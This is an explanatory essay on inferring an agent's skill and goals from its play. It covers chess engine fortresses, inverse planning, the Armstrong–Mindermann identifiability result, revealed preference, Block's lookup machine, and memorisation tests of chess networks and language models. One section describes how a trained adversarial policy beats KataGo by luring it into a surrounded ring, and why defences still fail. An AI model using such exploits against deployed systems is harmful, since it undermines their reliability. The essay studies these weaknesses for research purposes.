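A known example is the fortress in chess, where one side has fewer pieces but can't lose because the other side has no way in. Often the pawns block each other across the whole board, and the defender only has to move the king back and forth.

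The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress that a beginner could recognise as a draw. White can move the extra rooks anywhere, but Black doesn't have to take them. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until its search can reach a draw under the 50-move rule. White can also draw with a rook against a rook, a knight and a bishop in a 2017 study by the grandmaster Miguel Illescas, which ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* set as a challenge for readers and their engines.

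A chess engine can score a position wrongly and still play the right moves. Datta's *CHESS#1244* describes a blocked position by the physicist Roger Penrose that engines score as lost for White. An engine playing White nevertheless finds the right moves and draws, while still scoring the position as lost. In Arbital's terms, the engine's play passes the test of efficiency there even though its estimate fails.

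The wrong score matters more when the engine must decide whether to allow a fortress. The Spectator describes an April 2025 game in which Stockfish, playing White against Leela Chess Zero, evaluated its position as almost certainly winning. Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress that White's rooks and queen could not enter, and Stockfish was still manoeuvring them 32 moves later. A human could easily see the problem. Stockfish still won the match.

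According to comments on the forum post, Stockfish's developers haven't removed this weakness because fortresses are rare. They test every change in a long series of games between versions of the program, and fortresses come up too seldom in those games for code that detects them to have been worth the added complexity. One commenter thinks the developers could fix the problem fairly easily if they accepted a slightly weaker program overall. The weakness persists for much the same reason as a company's bad strategy, because it rarely hurts results.

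### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) applied his rule to Go while AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol. Professionals had thought that AlphaGo was making mistakes. Yudkowsky laughed at the idea, and compared believing you can spot AlphaGo's errors to believing you can see a profitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

AlphaGo then lost game four, playing a run of absurd moves after Lee's move 78. Yudkowsky added a note that this partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow but a few were just stupid. He still held that no human could see a flaw in a chess program's play by eye, which is hard to reconcile with fortresses.

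In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go AI. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo kept rating its chances of winning as high until it was too late to save the ring. Team member Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

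Anyone who knows the trick can predict KataGo's error many moves ahead, so in these positions KataGo isn't efficient even relative to an amateur. It probably never learned to handle such rings because it trained against copies of itself, which rarely build them.

The weakness has been difficult to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on the kind of position that exposes the weakness, the second trained it against a series of newly trained attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90 per cent of their games against each defended program, mostly with variations on the same trick.

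In an unsigned exchange below Arbital's article on efficiency, one commenter objects that efficiency is rarely what matters in arguments about AI, because a system can be very powerful or dangerous without being better than people in every way. The reply defends the concept as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will do something a person can see is foolish. It also claims that a program couldn't be superhuman at chess without being efficient at it. For Go, KataGo is a strong counterexample, since it beats the best humans in normal play and still makes errors that amateurs can predict. The objection looks right, and an observer can't infer efficiency from a long run of victories.

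### When to defer

An observer who sees a stronger player make a senseless-looking move should first check that player's record in similar positions. Thousands of wins in ordinary chess are strong evidence of skill in an ordinary middlegame, but weak evidence of skill in a locked position where the king shuffles behind a wall of pawns. She should also check whether the position resembles a known blind spot. If a chess engine rates its position as winning but makes no progress, or if KataGo has a ring of stones with enemy stones inside and outside it, even a weak player has good reason to trust her own judgment.

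After that, she can watch whether later moves take advantage of the odd one. If White offered the knight as part of a plan, the offer should lead to something, such as an attack that would have been impossible with the knight still on the board. But a strong player who blundered the knight will also make the best of what is left, and an admirer can easily mistake the recovery for a plan. Omar would do better to say on move ten what he expects to see by move twenty, and to count it against his theory if nothing like it appears.

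If Omar always defers to White, nothing can count against his belief that White is the stronger player. He can take every strange move as a sign of depth, and if White loses, he can say that White was testing an idea or, like Vera, wanted to lose. Any of these excuses might sometimes be true. But Yudkowsky's weak player had a real belief about Kasparov because a defeat would have counted against it, and a defeat no longer counts against Omar's.

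Suppose there are no draws and Omar starts with even odds between two hypotheses: White wins 90 per cent of games against this opponent, or White wins half of them. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.8, and each loss divides them by 5. After five wins and five losses, the odds should be about 165 to 1 against the first hypothesis. If Omar counts the wins but explains away the losses, he will put the odds at about 19 to 1 in favour.

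## Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

When Omar says that White wanted to lose, he keeps his belief in White's skill by changing his mind about White's goal. Any observer can do this, because a bad result can come from poor planning or from an unusual goal. Psychologists and computer scientists have a method for estimating goals and planning ability together, which works well when the observer already knows a good deal about one of them.

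### Inverse planning

Inverse planning means working back from observed actions to the goals, beliefs and planning ability that probably produced them. The observer considers different combinations of these and calculates how probable the observed actions would be for an agent with each combination. She then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination is, given the actions.

She therefore needs a rule for how an imperfect planner chooses. The usual one is the softmax rule. If action a has value Q(a) to the agent, the probability of choosing it is

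P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / (the sum of exp(Q(b)/τ) over every available action b)

τ measures carelessness. When τ is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the agent chooses almost at random. In between, the agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Regan and Haworth use a different curve for the same purpose in their chess model, and they assume that the player wants the best move.

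Suppose a mouse is looking for a treat that is equally likely to be in any of ten squares. Eight are in a near room, three steps away, and two are in a far room, five steps away in the opposite direction. The mouse can see a whole room once it gets there. If it tries the near room first, it reaches the right room after 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 11 = 4.6 steps on average, because one time in five it has to go back and on to the far room. Trying the far room first takes 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 13 = 11.4 steps on average.

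Let the value of each choice be minus the average number of steps. A careful mouse (τ = 2) tries the far room first about 3 per cent of the time, and a careless one (τ = 10) about 34 per cent. If the mouse goes to the far room first, that is evidence that it is careless, by about ten to one.

But perhaps some mice can smell the treat. The table shows how an observer should change her opinion if she first gives this a 10 per cent chance, and the mouse then goes to the far room and finds the treat there.

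| Kind of mouse | At the start | After it heads for the far room | After it finds the treat there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, can't smell the treat | 45% | 8% | 6% |
| Careless, can't smell the treat | 45% | 82% | 58% |
| Careful, can smell the treat | 10% | 11% | 36% |

Seeing which room the mouse chooses hardly changes the probability that it can smell the treat, but seeing it find the treat more than triples that probability. So it is sometimes reasonable to judge a searcher by the result, because success can be evidence of knowledge that the observer can't see.

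### How people judge a searching mouse

In *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues showed people films of a mouse searching a maze for food. The mouse knew the layout but not where the food was. Some mice searched nearly optimally, while others made noisy choices or forgot which squares they had already checked. Some started with a correct hunch about the food's location, which represented luck. Observers rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5.

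| Mouse | Average rating, first experiment | Average rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Planned well and was lucky | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Planned well and was unlucky | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Made some noisy choices | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Had a correct hunch | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Made noisy choices and forgot | 3.0 | not included |
| Very forgetful and inefficient | 1.6 | 1.2 |

In the first experiment, 12 observers recruited at a university watched 30 films. They rated good planners almost equally whether or not they were lucky. They rated mice with a correct hunch clearly lower than the good planners. Forgetful mice received low ratings, perhaps partly because the squares a mouse had seen stayed marked on the screen, so the observers could see at once that it was wasting its time. A ranking of the mice by how well they planned accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the numbers of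 moves and repeat visits together accounted for about 32 per cent.

The second experiment used 30 observers recruited online and 40 films, 19 of which stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the food. These films come closest to the problem of judging an agent early on. Observers rated good choices only 0.17 points higher than bad ones, with both averages near the middle of the scale.

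That small difference hides a split among the observers. Kryven and colleagues found that 19 of the 30 judged mainly by strategy. These observers gave good planners similar ratings whether they were lucky or unlucky, and in the unfinished films they rated good choices 0.32 points higher than bad ones. The other 11 relied on the outcome or on surface cues such as the length of the path. They gave lucky good planners 4.9 and unlucky ones 3.3, and didn't distinguish good choices from bad in the unfinished films.

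The observers were grouped by their ratings, so those ratings were bound to differ somewhat between the groups. But the observers had also written down how they decided. Two people read these explanations and agreed that eight observers had judged by outcome, and all eight were in the outcome group.

Kryven and colleagues suggest that this group may have credited lucky mice with an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell. If so, the group reasoned much like the observer in the last column of the table of mice that may smell the treat. The group might also have believed that good luck comes to those who deserve it, which would be a real mistake about the mouse.

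Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, in *Plans or Outcomes* (2021), ran three more experiments with mazes of this kind. They measured the outcome by how well the agent had done when it reached the goal, and planning by how close its actions came to those of an ideal planner. Observers used both, and still judged the planning when they didn't see the outcome. The weight each person gave to plans and outcomes correlated with their capacity for cognitive reflection, the habit of checking intuitive answers, which the bat-and-ball puzzle tests. The researchers conclude that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental capacity, and otherwise rely on outcomes.

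Kryven's doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence*, offers similar evidence. It compared how well people planned their own searches with how they judged others. Better planners gave more credit for efficiency, while weaker planners were more likely to judge by the outcome. Most participants could plan between one and five decisions ahead. An observer who can't work out a good route herself has trouble recognising one, which is Ruth's difficulty with the knight.

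### When the goal is in doubt

Everyone watching these films knew what the mouse was looking for. Suppose instead that the observer doesn't know whether White wants to win. In each of several games, White has to choose between a winning move and a losing move, and chooses the losing one. The observer considers three kinds of player. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a careful player who wants to win (τ = 0.5) picks the losing move 12 per cent of the time, and a careless one (τ = 2) picks it 38 per cent of the time. A careful player who wants to lose picks it 88 per cent of the time.

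The observer starts by giving a 2 per cent chance to the explanation that White wants to lose, and 49 per cent to each of the other two explanations. After one losing choice, White is most likely to be careless (71 per cent), and the chance that White wants to lose is only 7 per cent. After five losing choices in a row, the chance that White wants to lose rises to 74 per cent. Under the softmax rule, even an extremely careless player who wants to win gets about half of such choices right by accident, so a long run of wrong ones suggests that White wants to lose.

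People can do worse than chance without wanting to. A beginner who thinks stalemate counts as a win will keep turning won games into draws. The observer needs to allow for systematic mistakes like this one, so she has to decide which ones to include.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who allows for any kind of mistake by the agent. They describe the agent by a goal and a planner. The goal scores every action in every situation, and the planner turns the goal into a policy, which is a complete list of what the agent would do in each situation. They ask whether an observer who knows the whole policy can split it back into the goal and the planner.

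She can't, even in principle. If White loses by playing the worst move every time, at least three explanations fit perfectly.

| Explanation | What White wants | How White chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Bad play to win | To win | Takes the worst move for that goal |
| Good play to lose | To lose | Takes the best move for that goal |
| Indifference | Nothing | Plays these moves whatever the goal is |

Most players mix good moves with bad ones, so their play is not optimal for either winning or losing. The proof therefore uses a less natural goal, under which whatever the policy does in each situation scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

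1. A planner that always takes the action with the highest score will follow the policy exactly. White then counts as a perfect planner who wants to play precisely these moves.
2. Now reverse the sign of every score and use a planner that always takes the lowest. The two reversals cancel out, so White makes the same moves as a perfectly bad planner with the opposite goal.
3. Finally, set every score to zero and use a planner that ignores scores and follows the policy anyway. White makes the same moves again without wanting anything.

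The double reversal also applies to the true explanation, whatever it is. If White wants to win and plans in some complicated human way, a White who wanted to lose and planned in the reverse way would behave identically in every situation. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is always 1, so no observation can favour either.

Watching White in new settings doesn't help, because the policy already covers them. This makes the problem worse than some other ambiguities in inferring goals from behaviour. For example, if researchers knew that White was a perfect planner, they could narrow down White's goal by watching White in enough different environments.

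Armstrong and Mindermann consider computer programs that learn what people want by watching them and then act on it. They apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that this could go badly without further assumptions. Whatever such a program does, some goal consistent with the person's behaviour makes the program's shortfall at least half the worst possible one.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

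The explanation that a player's only goal is to play exactly the moves she plays sounds contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this objection by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity (K).

Any explanation that fits must produce the policy when the planner is applied to the goal. A program for the explanation therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short addition. In the other direction, a programmer who has the policy can build each of the three odd explanations with another short addition. So

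K(odd explanation) ≤ K(policy) + c₁ ≤ K(true explanation) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the additions. However complicated White's play is, the true explanation can be shorter than the odd ones only by this small amount. Similarly, the mirror-image explanation adds just two reversals to the true one, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

The length of each explanation depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the agent with no goal runs about as fast as the policy itself.

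Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the odd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details made the reasonable explanation just 100 bits longer than an odd one, and each extra bit halved its starting probability, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable.

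This conjecture is less convincing than the proof. If White's moves come from a wish to win and a particular way of thinking, the shortest way to describe the policy may be to describe both. The odd explanations would then have the true one hidden inside them, so it would be about as short as they are. But the observer still couldn't choose between explanations of about the same length.

### What consistent choices show

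Economists have a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they buy, an approach called revealed preference theory. They make it manageable by assuming how the buyer plans, namely that she chooses whatever she likes best among the things she can afford. They also assume that she prefers more to less.

These assumptions rule out some behaviour. Suppose apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and Maya spends £9 on four apples and one loaf. She could have bought one apple and four loaves for £6, so she seems to prefer the first basket. The next day the prices are swapped, and she spends £9 on one apple and four loaves, although the first basket would now cost £6. Each time, she turned down a basket that would have left her with £3 to spend on more food. No fixed set of preferences in which more is better can explain both choices.

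In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a fixed set of preferences can explain a finite list of purchases if and only if the list contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer loops through several purchases. Economists can measure how serious the contradictions are by calculating how far they would have to shrink the buyer's budgets to remove them. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1, and Maya scores about 0.67 because each basket she rejected cost two-thirds of what she spent.

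Afriat's theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because it assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, every list of purchases would pass Afriat's test, because it could have come from a buyer who cared about nothing, who is the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's agent with no goal.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this kind of score to measure the quality of people's decisions. They gave more than 1,000 Dutch adults the kind of two-account test that Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues later used. The average score was about 0.88. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between people. This suggests that consistency reflects something useful outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that consistency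 makes people richer.

A low score is evidence of mistakes if the person's goals stayed the same throughout, but a high score shows only that the choices fit some goal. Someone who always puts everything in the first account is perfectly consistent, even when the second would pay twice as much with the same probability. A chess program that always plays the worst legal move is also perfectly consistent. To expose habits like always choosing the first account, Choi and colleagues also tested each person's choices together with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped.

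### Ways to pin down the goal

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Their theorem is a more serious problem in practice if the observer has to assume a lot.

In a game or an experiment, an observer can often take the goal from the rules. *Approximate planning in spatial search* describes a version of the maze task in which human players are told to reach a hidden exit in as few steps as possible. The observer can then treat a roundabout route as poor planning. But the rules only define success, and a player may want something else, as Vera does when she loses her first game on purpose.

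The observer also has to know the rules. *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 121 board games in which players place pieces on a grid. In most of them, completing a line wins the game, but in some it loses the game. An observer who mistook the second kind for the first would think a skilful player was avoiding every chance to win.

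Watching the agent in many settings can't refute the mirror-image explanation, but it shows how much an observer would have to accept to believe it. Suppose White also eats lunch every day and crosses roads safely. On the mirror-image explanation, White wants to go hungry and be run over, and fails at both year after year. To reject this, the observer only has to assume that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want in familiar matters. Almost nobody would dispute that assumption, but it doesn't follow from anything she has seen.

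This assumption still leaves the observer uncertain about less familiar tasks. A person who crosses roads well may play chess badly, so she can't infer how well White plans in chess from how well White crosses roads.

An experimenter can learn more by changing the incentives. Suppose White again chooses between a winning and a losing move, following the softmax rule. If winning is worth D more to White than losing, then

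ln(chance of the winning move / chance of the losing move) = D/τ

We can infer only the ratio of D to τ from White's choices. A careless player who badly wants to win can therefore behave just like a more careful player who wants it less.

Suppose White picks the winning move 73 per cent of the time without payment, and 95 per cent of the time when the experimenter adds £10 for each win. The log odds are about 1 and 3, so D/τ = 1 and (D + 10)/τ = 3, which gives τ = 5 and D = 5. The experimenter can now distinguish White's own wish to win, worth about £5, from White's carelessness, which τ measures.

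The calculation assumes that White wants the money. If White disliked money and planned in reverse, the same percentages would give the opposite signs for both numbers. It also assumes that the payment doesn't affect how carefully White thinks. If White concentrates harder with £10 at stake, some of the improvement comes from a lower τ, and the estimate of D is wrong. The payment may also be too small to outweigh other reasons for losing. A £10 prize wouldn't stop Vera from throwing a game to win a bet worth ten times as much.

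Researchers can also replace the softmax rule with a more realistic account of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues on people who give too much weight to immediate rewards. An observer who treats all errors as random will conclude that someone who keeps giving in to temptation wants the tempting thing most. Evans and colleagues included the bias in their model and estimated it together with the person's preferences.

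Collins and colleagues model a novice as a player who looks one step ahead. She scores each move by how much it extends her own lines, how much it blocks her opponent's, and how near it is to the centre, then chooses by the softmax rule. In studies with more than 1,000 people, this model matched the judgements and moves of people new to these games better than models that search much more deeply.

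A model like this helps to distinguish a weak player from one who is trying to lose. A novice who looks one step ahead may miss a trap that takes three moves to close, but she should usually block a line that her opponent is about to complete. If she repeatedly leaves such lines open, inexperience is a poor explanation. This inference depends on the model being right about novices. The model was tested only on games that involve making lines on a grid, so it may not describe beginners at chess.

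The remaining option is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. In this situation the two goals are exact opposites, but either would lead her to call.

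If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when those chances were high or low. If Alice were human, the observer could watch what she does when she already knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that would again depend on assumptions about how people behave.

In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) found that people use such information when they have it. They taught participants a simple programming language in about ten minutes, then showed them pairs of maze-solving agents and the programs that controlled each agent. Across three tasks with 598 people, participants tended to prefer programs that reached the goal in fewer steps, were shorter, or would solve more mazes.

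Some pairs of agents took the same steps and failed in the same way, so their behaviour gave no reason to prefer either. Participants still tended to choose the program that would have solved more of the other possible mazes. However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading a program helps only if the observer knows what its parts stand for. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might measure something else, and the parts of a human brain have no labels at all.

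## What success and failure each show about ability

An observer who can't read or understand an agent's program has to judge its ability from what it gets right and wrong. Repeated success sets a lower bound on the agent's capability if luck, help and memory can't explain it. A failure sets an upper bound only if the agent was trying, understood the task and had the means to do it.

Suppose Ruth gives a stranger a chess problem that a good solver gets right 95 per cent of the time and a poor one 5 per cent of the time. If nothing interferes, a right answer favours "good" by 19 to 1, and a wrong answer favours "poor" by the same ratio. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the stranger misread the diagram and will fail regardless of ability. A good solver then fails 24 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) and a poor one 96 per cent, so a wrong answer favours "poor" by only 4 to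 1. A right answer still favours "good" by 19 to 1, because nobody who misread the diagram gets the problem right.

A 20 per cent chance that the stranger already knew the solution would do the reverse, weakening the evidence from a right answer to 4 to 1 and leaving the evidence from a wrong one at 19 to 1. So the arithmetic alone doesn't make success stronger evidence than failure. But in practice, Ruth can usually do more about the things that make a success misleading. She can write a new problem to rule out memory, watch the stranger to rule out help, and set twenty problems to rule out luck. If the stranger solves all twenty, she can be 95 per cent confident that his success rate on such problems is at least 86 per cent.

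She learns less from twenty failures if they might share a cause, such as the player's belief that the pawns move in the opposite direction. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a lasting misunderstanding like this, no run of failures, however long, can favour "poor" by more than 5 to 1.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists describe the same problem using a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s, between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. Competence is close to what we have been calling capability, but it refers to what the agent knows rather than what it can do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English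 speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the right form.

Babies drop their favourite toys, which could be because they don't know that unsupported objects fall or because of their poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore put on puppet shows for babies in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, so they seem to have known about falling all along.

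Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that a failure reflects a lack of ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. The conclusion still isn't certain, because some other obstacle may have remained.

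Firestone wants researchers to take the same care when they compare people with machines. An image-recognition program may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually describe a picture in any words. If the program gives a stranger answer than the person does, the limited choice of labels may be part of the reason.

### Measuring success in bits

To rule out luck, an observer needs to know how unlikely the success would have been by chance. Yudkowsky proposes a measure of this in *Measuring Optimization Power*:

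bits = log₂(1 / share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of one quarter, so the agent scores 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million.

The score depends on which outcomes the observer counts and how she ranks them. Suppose White has all 16 pieces and 32 legal moves, and plays the best move.

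| What the observer counts | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, ranked from best to worst | 1/32 | 5 |
| Every way of putting one of the 16 pieces on one of the 64 squares, with illegal moves ranked last | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Legal moves, ranked only by whether they win, as eight do | 8/32 | 2 |
| Legal moves, ranked for a player who wants to lose | 32/32 | 0 |

White has made the same move in every row. The last row depends on White's goal, which behaviour alone can't settle.

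In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader raises a further difficulty by imagining two tasks that each require writing out ten million ones and zeros. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. This is much harder, but it scores fewer bits because many more strings qualify. The reply is that someone trying strings at random would find the first task harder. That is true, but it means the score measures how improbable a result is, not how much thought it took.

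Another comment points out that a score's improbability under chance is only half of a likelihood ratio. If any real planner would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence against a planner, even though chance would produce a score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

A third reader imagines telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The village idiot can now reach outcomes that Einstein can't, but is no more intelligent than before. So even a score too high to be luck may come from a stored answer rather than intelligence.

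### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation using only stored answers. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour, so a complete list of the sensible ones is possible in principle.
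2. A machine with this list would reply as sensibly as a person, whatever the judge typed.
3. The machine isn't intelligent, because all it does is look up lines that its programmers chose.
4. So an agent can behave exactly as an intelligent one would, in every situation the test could present, without being intelligent.

If Block is right, intelligence depends partly on how an agent produces its behaviour. Some critics reject the third premise and say that anything able to converse this well is intelligent, whatever is inside it. Their view is hard to share, because the machine does the same work to answer a deep question as to return a greeting. Others reply that the conversation shows the programmers' intelligence, and Block agrees. Similarly, when a chess player repeats moves that a coach worked out, the moves may show the coach's ability rather than the player's.

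The most common objection to Block's lookup table is that nobody could build it. If the judge types 20 remarks, and each could be any of a million sentences, the table must cover 10¹²⁰ sequences of remarks. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that he is asking what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. This is a good answer for a definition, but it doesn't help an observer judging a real agent. She knows that the agent doesn't contain such a table, so sensible replies to unexpected remarks are still strong evidence that it is somehow working out its replies.

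### Could a chess player be a table?

Chess has about as many possible games as this conversation has possible sequences of remarks. If each side has about 30 legal moves, there are roughly 1,000 ways for both sides to play one move, and so about 10¹²⁰ games of 40 moves a side. A table of best moves could be much smaller, though, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10⁴³ positions. A billion computers, each writing a billion entries a second, would need about 20 million times the age of the universe to list them.

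A table for one player can also leave out positions that the player's own moves avoid. At best, this might reduce the number of entries to around its square root, or a few times 10²¹. That is still millions of times more than the complete endgame tables for seven pieces. A player who keeps finding good moves in new positions is therefore not using a plain table. But the player may still be relying on memory, by recognising familiar patterns and adapting the moves that usually go with them.

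A chess network built at DeepMind is a good test case because it doesn't search ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it to predict Stockfish's scores for about 15 billion moves in 530 million positions. The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it wasn't just looking up positions.

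### Shuffled starting positions

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless. Lomasov and colleagues write that the large network plays at 2,750 Elo in standard chess but "closer to amateur level" in Chess960. They cite Ruoss and colleagues, who give different ratings for standard chess, 2,895 against humans and 2,299 against other programs, and who tested only a much smaller version of the network in Chess960. Playing mostly against programs, that version was rated 2,054 in standard chess and 1,539 in Chess960. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player with the lower rating would be expected to score about 5 per cent against a player with the higher one.

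So familiar positions did make the small network look stronger than it was, but probably not because it had memorised whole openings. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions before training, so their networks saw each common opening position only a handful of times. The small network may instead have learned patterns that hold in games from the normal starting position, such as where the king is usually safe.

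*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a network that learned to copy Stockfish's preferred moves. Its results depended on its opponents. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. But against the humans and programs it met on Lichess, its rating was almost the same in both games, at 1,550 and 1,571. The paper suggests that Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in either game, while humans also lose their memorised openings. A player's rating is relative to other players, so it falls only if the change hurts that player more than it hurts the opponents.

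The same network seems to have learned the rules of chess better than the strategy. In artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, it made a legal move 90 per cent of the time but chose Stockfish's top move only 2 per cent of the time. With so many extra pieces, several moves probably win, so the 2 per cent figure somewhat understates how well it played.

Lomasov and colleagues looked for human concepts in this same large network. Their best detector for a strongly placed knight was 84 per cent accurate in standard positions and 72 per cent in Chess960 positions. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had trained the detectors only on standard positions, so the detectors, rather than the network, may have failed to adapt.

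### Recall and reasoning in language models

Pleiss and colleagues tried to separate recall from reasoning in general-purpose language models, which learn chess mainly from text. They used 500 familiar positions, 500 near-familiar ones and 500 random ones. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. They made the near-familiar positions by playing ten random moves for each side, and kept only those that weren't in the database. For the random positions, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. The table shows how often two models proposed an illegal move when allowed as little reasoning as possible.

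| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The quality of the moves also fell sharply. Gemini lost an average of 0.14 pawns a move in familiar positions and 7.3 in random ones, counting each illegal move as a loss of ten pawns. Random positions may be harder, but that can't easily explain the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. Pleiss and colleagues therefore treat the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models can't apply the rules reliably without familiar patterns.

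That conclusion is reasonable for these models under these conditions, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what they can do. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude reached the length limit on its answer, usually after starting to reason against instructions. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves falls from 72 to 54 per cent. The models also had to read each position from a line of text, and no human group did the same. A person who plays legally at a board might also make illegal moves working from the text alone.

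When GPT-5 used moderate rather than minimal reasoning, its average loss fell by 77 per cent in familiar positions, 85 per cent in near-familiar ones and 65 per cent in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps these models use what they remember, partly because each extra word of reasoning helped less in unfamiliar positions. But we would then expect reasoning to help most in familiar positions, and it helped more in near-familiar ones. GPT-5 still played badly in random positions, losing the equivalent of about three pawns a move. The newest model in the study came out in February 2026, so the exact rates will soon be out of date.

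### Why early moves are the worst sample

Opening moves are the weakest evidence of whether a chess player is reasoning or remembering. Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games between strong players by choosing among Stockfish's three best moves each turn, then checked each position against a database of more than 2.7 million games. Nearly all the early positions were in the database, but new ones appeared after about move nine. The share of positions already in the database dropped quickly, was lowest around move thirty, and rose again late in the game, when few enough pieces remained for endgame tables to apply. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7 per cent of the positions in a new set of games had also been in their training data, and most of these came from very early in the game.

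Suppose a memoriser and a master both know the first ten moves of an opening, so those moves don't show which player is which. In new positions, the master finds a good move 80 per cent of the time and the memoriser 30 per cent. Each good move there favours the player being the master by 8 to 3, and ten in a row by about 18,000 to 1. This is why chess rating methods that judge players by their moves skip the opening.

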